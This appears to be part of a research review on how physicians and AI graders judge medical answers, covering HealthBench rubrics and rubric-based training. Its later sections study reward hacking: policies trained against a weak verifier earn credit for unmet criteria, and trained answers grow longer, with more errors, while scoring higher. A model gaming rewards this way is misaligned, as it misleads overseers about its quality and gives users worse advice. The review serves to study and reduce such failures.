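The researchers measured the ability to tell correct solutions from flawed ones and the ability to name the actual error in a flawed one. The table shows the results for the second ability.

| Material | Specialists named the error | Best AI model named it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 85% | 82% |
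| US law, sentence by sentence | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 60% | 77% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 26% | 40% |

The startling medical result rests on a single clinician, who also did poorly on the simpler task. The clinician's F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers that a rater approves with the share of approved answers that are correct, was 0.55. Approving all 222 answers would have scored about 0.44, and the best model scored 0.94.

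The surgery figure may be so much higher partly because it comes from a majority vote of three clinicians, although the task is also different. The scoring was also strict, because an AI model compared each rater's description of the error with one specialist's notes. A clinician who pointed out a different genuine flaw would have received no credit.

In the last row, the argument reaches the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. Specialists found the fault about a quarter of the time, and manual inspection showed that both people and models often overlooked subtle mistakes when the conclusion was right. A developer who pays specialists to check reasoning as well as final answers should expect them to miss many of these faults.

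*FindTheFlaws* is mainly a tool for testing remedies. For example, researchers can show the same flawed solution to raters with and without an AI critic and count how many find the real error. Its human baselines come from specialists, so they give an idea of the performance that assisted non-specialists would have to match, but they do not show how much better specialists do than non-specialists.

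### How far specialists agree

When a question has a single right verdict, two specialists who disagree about whether an answer is correct cannot both be right. The rate at which specialists agree therefore limits how accurate they can be.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge short answers from five AI models to 200 medical study questions. All ten physicians rated the same set, which had five answers per question. They could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. They worked independently and did not discuss their standards, but they could see the reference answer.

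The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The mean kappa over all pairs of physicians was 0.612, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two physicians each approved 40% of answers at random, they would both approve 16% and both reject 36%, so they would agree on 52%. With the same approval rates, a kappa of 0.612 corresponds to agreement on about 81% of answers and disagreement on 19%. One of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, or about 9%. Any mistakes they share would raise it further.

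These raters disagreed a lot even though they had the reference answer, so lack of knowledge can explain only part of the disagreement. They also had to decide whether a vague or incomplete answer was good enough, and the guidelines left room for judgment. Physicians also disagree when grading against the more specific criteria of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

A single physician's agreement rose somewhat, to 0.709, when measured against the consensus of the other physicians. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 on the corresponding comparison, so a general-purpose model given the reference answer was almost as good a rater as another physician. However, four of the five models that had answered the questions rated their own answers more favorably than unrelated models did. Physicians also abstained more often as questions got harder, while seven of the nine AI raters almost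 never abstained.

### When specialists supply the training signal

All of these comparisons keep the answers fixed. The harder test of a remedy requires training one policy on specialists' preferences and another on non-specialists', then comparing how often each policy is correct. None of the studies did this. Hosking and colleagues came closest, but they compared finished models from different companies and did not vary the raters.

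Much of the disagreement among the German physicians was probably scattered, so it should harm training less than mistakes that many specialists share. Specialists seem to share mistakes in handling citations. Only one of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' ten scientists noticed invented citation details without being prompted, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A policy trained on ratings from people like these would receive almost no penalty for a false reference and might well be rewarded for it. Hiring more specialists would cost more but would not change that unless someone also told them to open the references.

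## Physicians' written criteria for grading medical answers

The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study found more false citation details once they had a list of errors to look for. A rubric extends that idea to the whole answer. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, is a large and closely studied example. Physicians wrote its criteria, and a model applies them. OpenAI also released thousands of the physicians' own gradings, so other researchers could examine where experts disagree.

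### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to build 5,000 medical conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, count 48,562 grading criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many and cover behavior that physicians strongly agreed on, such as sending emergencies to urgent care.

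Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points in one conversation, for instance, and recommending a double dose of warfarin (a blood thinner) after a missed one costs 8 in another. Both examples come from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, who used the criteria to grade Google's AI search summaries. About 30% of the criteria they applied describe content to avoid. The score is a fraction of the points available for good content:

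score = (points for good content present − points for bad content present) / (all points available for good content)

Suppose a user who forgot yesterday's warfarin tablet asks whether to take two today and gets this answer: "Take only your usual dose today. Missing one tablet is very common, so don't worry about it."

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to take only the usual dose | +8 | Yes | 8 |
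| Advises telling the clinic that monitors the treatment | +5 | No | 0 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +7 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | No | 0 |
| Implies that missed doses do no harm | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The criteria for good content total 20 points and the answer earns 4, so it scores 0.20. The last row is debatable, though, because a physician who reads "don't worry about it" as ordinary reassurance would mark that criterion as not met, which would double the score to 0.40.

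An answer that recommended the double dose and got nothing else right would score −0.40. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single answers and limits only the overall average to between 0 and 1, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarizing medical evidence, uses the same formula but raises every negative score to zero, so a dangerous answer scores no worse than an empty one.

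Because the points are added together, points for routine good behavior can make up for missing clinical content. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. The models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. The researchers' main score therefore gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. This rule lowers the best model's result from 52.1% to 32.9%.

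### Comparing the automatic grader with physicians

HealthBench's standard grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and classifies whether the answer meets that criterion. OpenAI also had physicians grade answers against the 34 consensus criteria and compared their grades with the model's.

The comparison uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader cannot score well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

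GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from about 55% to 75%, both between the model and physicians and among physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 gradings and found 0.707 for the model against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against each other.

So the model predicts a physician's verdict about as well as a second physician would. This doesn't show that the model is accurate, since no one established which physician was right when two disagreed. One model's errors are also likely to be more consistent than those of nearly 200 physicians, which would make them easier for a policy to exploit even at the same error rate.

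Changing the grader can also change scores considerably. Inspect Evals, which uses a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, as its grader, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.205 on a sample of 250 conversations from HealthBench's hardest subset, while OpenAI reported 0.02. Some of that difference may come from the sample. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark compared graders on the same answers, and GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A uniformly strict grader lowers every score without necessarily changing which answer scores highest. When Zheng and colleagues switched from GPT-5.1 to a more lenient grader, four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

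Small faults in wording can mislead a grader too. *EvidenceAgentBench* tested its rubric on empty answers, which should meet no criterion. In 14 of 30 cases, the grader treated the empty answer as a refusal to help and applied the penalty for refusing. Rewriting the criterion to require an explicit refusal fixed the problem.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed OpenAI's data from this check, which consists of 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion. In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

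Chance could account for much of the agreement on the rest, since two physicians who each marked 77% of items as met at random would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the physicians' actual agreement is a kappa of only about 0.38, well below the 0.61 among Philipp and colleagues' German physicians, who could consult a reference answer.

To find out what caused the splits, Borgohain and Mariathas coded every verdict as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and used a statistical model to divide the variation among three sources.

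| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The value in the first row is small because few physicians were generally strict or lenient. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The second row mostly reflects that answers meet some criteria more often than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

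They overstate the noise in how physicians respond to particular cases by attributing all of the remaining 81.8% to it. Their model has no term for the individual answer, so the remainder also contains real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. A disagreement rate of 22% between pairs of physicians implies that about three-fifths of the total variation comes from physicians giving different verdicts on the same case. Their main conclusion, that most disagreement depends on the particular combination of physician, answer and criterion, still holds.

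Physicians disagreed most often on borderline answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where they marked over 94% of an answer's criteria as met, and on 38.5% where they marked less than half as met. This pattern is partly circular because the same votes measure both the answer's quality and the disagreement about it. With two physicians, a 50% pass rate on a case is by definition a disagreement. When the researchers excluded each case's own votes from the quality measure, the relationship remained but explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

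Zheng and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 models, and agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models. The disagreements often involved broadly sensible answers that only implied something, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or who should avoid a drug, so graders had to decide whether a hint was enough to meet the criterion.

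Missing information makes disagreement more likely. Physicians had separately labeled some HealthBench conversations as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, and others as involving questions that medicine has not settled.

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
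| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians don't disagree more when the medical evidence is unsettled, since they can easily agree that an answer should say so. They have more difficulty agreeing when a user asks about a fever without giving the patient's age. One physician may picture a healthy adult and another a newborn, and the same advice can be reasonable for the adult but dangerous for the newborn.

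Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The effect could still matter in practice, because if physicians had split on conversations with missing context only as often as on the others, this part of the data would have had about 30% fewer splits. This estimate assumes that the missing context caused the disagreement, which the researchers did not test by supplying it.

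### More experts or more precise wording

These results suggest that screening out unusually strict or lenient physicians would achieve little. Matching physicians to cases in their specialty also made no measurable difference, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so they could have missed an effect.

Collecting more verdicts per case is more promising, if the splits are scattered. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* verdicts when a single verdict has reliability *r* and the errors are independent:

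reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With *r* at 0.38, five physicians together would reach about 0.75. The true gain depends on how much of the disagreement is chance and how much reflects stable differences of opinion. HealthBench's data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Some of the disagreement is probably chance. In a study by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and, for one type of borderline case, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Where physicians hold different but stable views, more votes would show how opinion is divided but wouldn't settle who is right.

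More precise wording appears to reduce disagreement only slightly. Criteria that call for a value judgment, such as whether advice is "appropriate", produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but this difference explained about 1% of the disagreement. However, OpenAI had already chosen all 34 criteria because physicians agreed on them, and every verdict in the data concerns a written criterion. The analysis can therefore show that refining a decent criterion helps little, but not how much physicians would have disagreed with no criteria at all.

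### Grading with and without a rubric

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of that in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which studies the notes that AI systems write after listening to a medical consultation. They had AI models grade how serious it would be for a note to omit or distort a given fact. Without a rubric, two leading models barely agreed (a kappa of 0.177). With a written rubric that defined critical, supporting and peripheral facts, two models reached 0.662.

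The models and the number of facts changed along with the rubric. The first pair of models were successive versions from one company and graded 171 facts, while the second pair came from different companies and graded 683. Unrelated models would normally agree less than related ones, so the rubric probably explains much of the increase in agreement. It also made the models grade more severely overall. The models could have agreed with each other by applying the same wrong standard, but clinicians gave similar grades. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, the physician who wrote the rubric graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching 14 exactly and differing by one level on the other six. An independent clinician matched 9 of 12 and differed by one level on the rest. Both clinicians graded only with the rubric, so these checks don't show whether it makes human graders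 more consistent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research compared broad principles with detailed criteria. Their system, RubricsTree, contains more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice and selects the ones relevant to each question. Its automatic verdicts agreed with those of a panel of one physician and five other health experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an earlier Google method that grades against general principles. These figures do not measure how closely the experts agreed with each other.

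In a second experiment, which did not depend on the panel, the same team replaced a user's health data with plausible but false values, such as an invented blood pressure, and checked whether the resulting advice scored lower. RubricsTree lowered the score in at least 97% of cases for every type of question. The older method did so in only 49% to 58%, so it often rated advice based on false data at least as highly as the original. Together, the studies suggest that replacing a general impression with specific criteria helps automatic graders a lot, though refining the wording of the criteria afterwards may not.

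Clinicians may disagree about what a rubric should contain even when it is applied consistently. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently write a rubric for each of 823 consultations. A model then used both rubrics to rank the same ten AI-written notes. When the model applied one rubric twice, it usually gave an identical score. But the rankings from the two clinicians' rubrics had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.38 to 0.43 in later rounds. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.4 means that the two rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order and 30% in opposite orders. An AI-written rubric agreed with the clinicians' rubrics about as well as those rubrics agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.46).

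The notes had improved by then, and many scored close to 100%, so there was less difference between them to rank. Clinicians' rubrics had agreed more in earlier rounds. Even so, a single consistent score can hide a disagreement that would have been obvious if two clinicians had graded the notes themselves.

Clinicians also struggled to put their preferences into words. Shah and colleagues asked each clinician to choose the best and worst of several notes before writing a rubric. They accepted the rubric only if the model scored the best note above the worst all three times it applied the rubric. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts, but the test is an easy way to catch a rubric that doesn't match its author's preferences.

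### Content that is missing

Fox and colleagues also studied a weakness that written criteria can partly correct. They prepared notes that matched the transcript of a consultation, then made faulty copies, removing one fact from 298 and adding or changing one in 202. AI graders scored the notes with the transcript available. The researchers tried eight versions of the task, varying what the grader had to check, the form of its answer and the number of attempts.

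The graders scored notes with an added or changed fact below the intact ones 79% to 94% of the time. They scored notes with a removed fact below the intact ones only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They were even less useful when grading a single note without its pair. The two versions that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

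Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a grader can compare an invented symptom with the transcript, whereas a missing allergy leaves no text to compare. A grader told only to check whether anything is missing first has to work out what the note should have contained. If so, rewording the question should achieve little, and supplying specific facts to look for should help. Different wording, repeated voting and automatic prompt optimization indeed failed to make the graders usable.

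The approach that helped was to list the facts established in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when a fact missing from one section appeared under another heading. A shorter checklist of about 25 items per consultation hardly helped, presumably because many of the missing facts were not on it.

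A HealthBench criterion such as "lists symptoms that need urgent care" works like the fact list, because the physician has already decided what the answer should include and the grader only has to look for it. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, the largest share of any category. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's search summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, a shortfall that a reader of a short, fluent summary could easily overlook. The criteria don't make it easier to detect omissions that the rubric's author did not foresee.

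People may not have this weakness. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the error was incorrect information or an omission. The comparison is loose because the task was different.

### Physicians as writers and editors

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers to HealthBench conversations. Some worked without AI, while others could start from a model's answers and improve them. Inspect Evals lists the scores.

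| Who wrote the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with answers from September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians with answers from April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

Physicians improved the older models' answers, but their changes to answers from models only about seven months newer made no difference overall.

The very low score for unaided physicians reflects the task more than their medical knowledge. As The Decoder notes, OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A rubric that gives points for each useful item also favors long answers, and this bias matters even more in training. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar result with different rubrics. Physicians at leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians judged that these met an average of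 only 10.19 of the 30 criteria. Each case and its criteria took 8 to 16 hours of physicians' time to write, so a single reply was unlikely to cover everything on the list.

Later comparisons gave physicians more favorable conditions. On HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of clinical tasks, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in OpenAI's product for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians compared answers directly and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those physicians had written under similar conditions. This makes it less likely that the models' advantage is just an effect of rubric scoring, although physicians can also favor a thorough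 and polished style, and OpenAI ran both comparisons on its own models.

If physicians' edits no longer improve a model's answers, the model will gain little on these tests from imitating the edited versions. Physicians may still help as judges, since one who would not have thought to mention a warning sign may recognize that it belongs in the answer. But the null result for editing also casts doubt on their judging, because a physician who spots a serious fault should usually be able to fix it. Either the physicians found few faults that the rubric counted, or they introduced about as many as they removed. OpenAI still relies heavily on physicians' judgment. They have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, which turns their feedback into new criteria.

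## Training a model against a rubric

A rubric can be used to train a model as well as to test it, with a verifier supplying the reward in place of a reward model. In published experiments, small models trained this way usually did better than models trained on overall scores from the same AI judge. Part of the gain is false, however. During training, a weak verifier increasingly credits criteria that the answers do not meet. Even with a strong verifier, a model can learn to write longer answers with more mistakes, apparently because most criteria describe what an answer should include and few describe what it should leave out.

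### Gains over holistic scoring

At the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for each question, working from a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria. They labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

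reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The policy generates 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more likely, so only reward differences between answers to the same question affect training.

The researchers also tried showing the verifier the whole rubric and asking it for a single score from 1 to 10. This combination of a rubric and a holistic rating worked best overall. In one experiment, they trained the policy on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

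| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Holistic score | 23.9% |
| Holistic score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, drawn from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the plain holistic score by 12 points, but giving the holistic judge a reference answer produced nearly two-thirds of that gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the information in a rubric rather than its format. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly" surpassed the comparison with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. Criteria written by physicians did no better than criteria a model derived from a good answer.

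GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, supplied the training rewards and also graded the paper's main HealthBench comparison. If the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, those mistakes would have raised its test score too. In that comparison, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than holistic scoring in relative terms. The researchers also tested the science models on GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have known answers, and found a relative gain of at most 7%.

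In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to everyday requests. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had several small models attempt each one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail, as weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the program's result counted for half of the score on that question. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

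The comparison below includes the same judge working without a checklist, and Skywork, a leading reward model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
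| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The policy improved on all five benchmarks when trained on the judge's checklist scores and got worse on all five when trained on its holistic scores. The paper's title overstates the results, because checklists beat the reward model only on the three benchmarks that test detailed instructions. The reward model did better on the two that test general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The checklist's gain was only 1.3 points on IFEval, which checks answers with programs. The other four benchmarks rely mainly on AI judges.

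Skywork also predicted people's preferences better than the checklists did on a standard test with fixed answers. On difficult conversations, it scored 89.9% and the checklists scored 80.7%. As with the automatic checkers that Gupta and Joshi survey, a reward's accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to the quality of the model trained with it.

Early on, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview satisfied the checklist. This hinted that longer training might lead to similar problems. Viswanathan and colleagues added a criterion to every checklist, at full weight, requiring a direct answer without irrelevant material.

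### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, examines how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. It distinguishes verifier failure, where the verifier credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, from an incomplete rubric. When a rubric is incomplete, the verifier may apply every criterion correctly while the answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers.

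An experiment on verifier failure trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, one for each combination of field (medicine or science) and verifier (weak or strong). The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs considerably more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

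Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions from its field. The researchers then looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the verifier marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

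Suppose the verifier newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria. If all three panel models reject eight of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that two panel models reject and one accepts doesn't count toward the rate, so the measure is conservative.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
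| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. The untrained model met few criteria, roughly 29%, and the verifier missed some of those, so it credited only about a third of all criteria. Nearly a third of those credits were therefore wrong, which accounts for most of the starting rate of 39%. The rise to 65% came during training.

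The rate alone could exaggerate the change, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The panel's own scores are a useful check. In the medical run with the weak verifier, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's scores kept rising.

Results on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, showed a similar pattern. Under the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near there. The weak verifier's early improvement was real, and about three-quarters as large as the strong verifier's best. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored higher overall, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

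Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had AI models describe and sort the reasons, which fell into three groups of similar size. The invented answers in the table below show how each failure might look for a criterion requiring the answer to state that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

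| What the verifier did | Share of cases | Answer it might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red blood cells do." |
| Treated implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless." |
| Accepted a related point in place of the exact one | 29.4% | "A pregnant woman's blood volume increases." |

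The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the share in each category was nearly the same for both. The researchers take this as a sign that the failures reflect general limits of checking answers against rubrics. However, the categories are broad and a single AI model sorted all the cases, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

The panel consists of models, so its verdicts can also be wrong. The researchers compared the panel members and both verifiers with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. Panel members had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. The strong verifier scored about 80, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong verifier therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and the weak one was only about four to six points behind.

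Some of the "exploitation" is probably ordinary disagreement about borderline answers. Zheng and colleagues' physicians also disagreed about answers that only implied the required point. This matters most for the strong verifier's steady 15 to 28%, which may contain a good deal of such disagreement. It doesn't explain why the rate rose under the weak verifier but not under the strong one. (The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so nobody checked the panel against people on the trained policy's own answers.)

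### Longer answers that score better and read worse

To study incomplete rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final model from the medical run that used the strong verifier. They showed the panel of three models both answers to each of 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

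The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The lower score for factual correctness can be misleading because it depends on the number of errors, regardless of the answer's length. One or two incorrect claims earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. When the researchers followed individual questions through training, answers that met more of the criteria for included content also contained more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect stayed about the same. The trained model seems to make more errors mainly because it makes more claims,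 though any of these errors could still harm a patient who acts on it.

The instructions to the judges also favored the untrained model. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but the contrast it draws is almost exactly the difference between the two models. Judges with neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often. No people compared the answers, so it is unclear which model physicians or patients would have chosen.

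The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where physicians had written the rubrics. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A stronger verifier also reduced the loss in quality. In GPT-5.4's ratings, medical models lost 2.26 points of overall quality when trained with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31.

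Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in what the criteria reward. They used an AI model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics, which models had also written. Criteria that require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid something, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

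A hypothetical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular facts and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer with four of the facts scores 0.5. A longer answer with six of them and a dangerous mistake scores 0.6, so training favors the longer answer. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

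The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. During the same training run, answers got longer, the policy met more criteria about included content, and errors increased. To show that the weighting caused the decline, researchers would have to train the same model again with more weight on avoiding faults. The HealthBench result fits the explanation, since 22.5% of the benchmark's weight concerns faults and the decline there was smaller, but its questions also differ in other ways.

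One earlier result suggests that adding such criteria may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think models are poor at writing pitfalls because it requires predicting which mistakes the policy will make. The HealthBench score may also not reflect the damage, since it mostly measures what a response includes.

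### Randomly removing criteria

As a simple fix, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, when calculating the reward at each training step. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to meet the "well-organized" criterion earns nothing for the summary whenever that criterion is left out.

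Over many steps, random removal leaves the average direction of the reward unchanged. What it adds is noise, and the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. If *f* is the share of criteria removed, the variance is approximately:

variance = f × (1 − f) × sum of (weight × lead)²

An answer's lead on a criterion is how far its verdict exceeds the group average. For an answer 4 weighted points ahead on one criterion, the squared leads sum to 16, whereas for an answer 1 point ahead on each of four criteria, they sum to 4. Both have the same total advantage, but the first gets a much noisier reward, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

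The experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to train Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different company, graded the trained models' answers to new questions. The late scores below are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | Late score with 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
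| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

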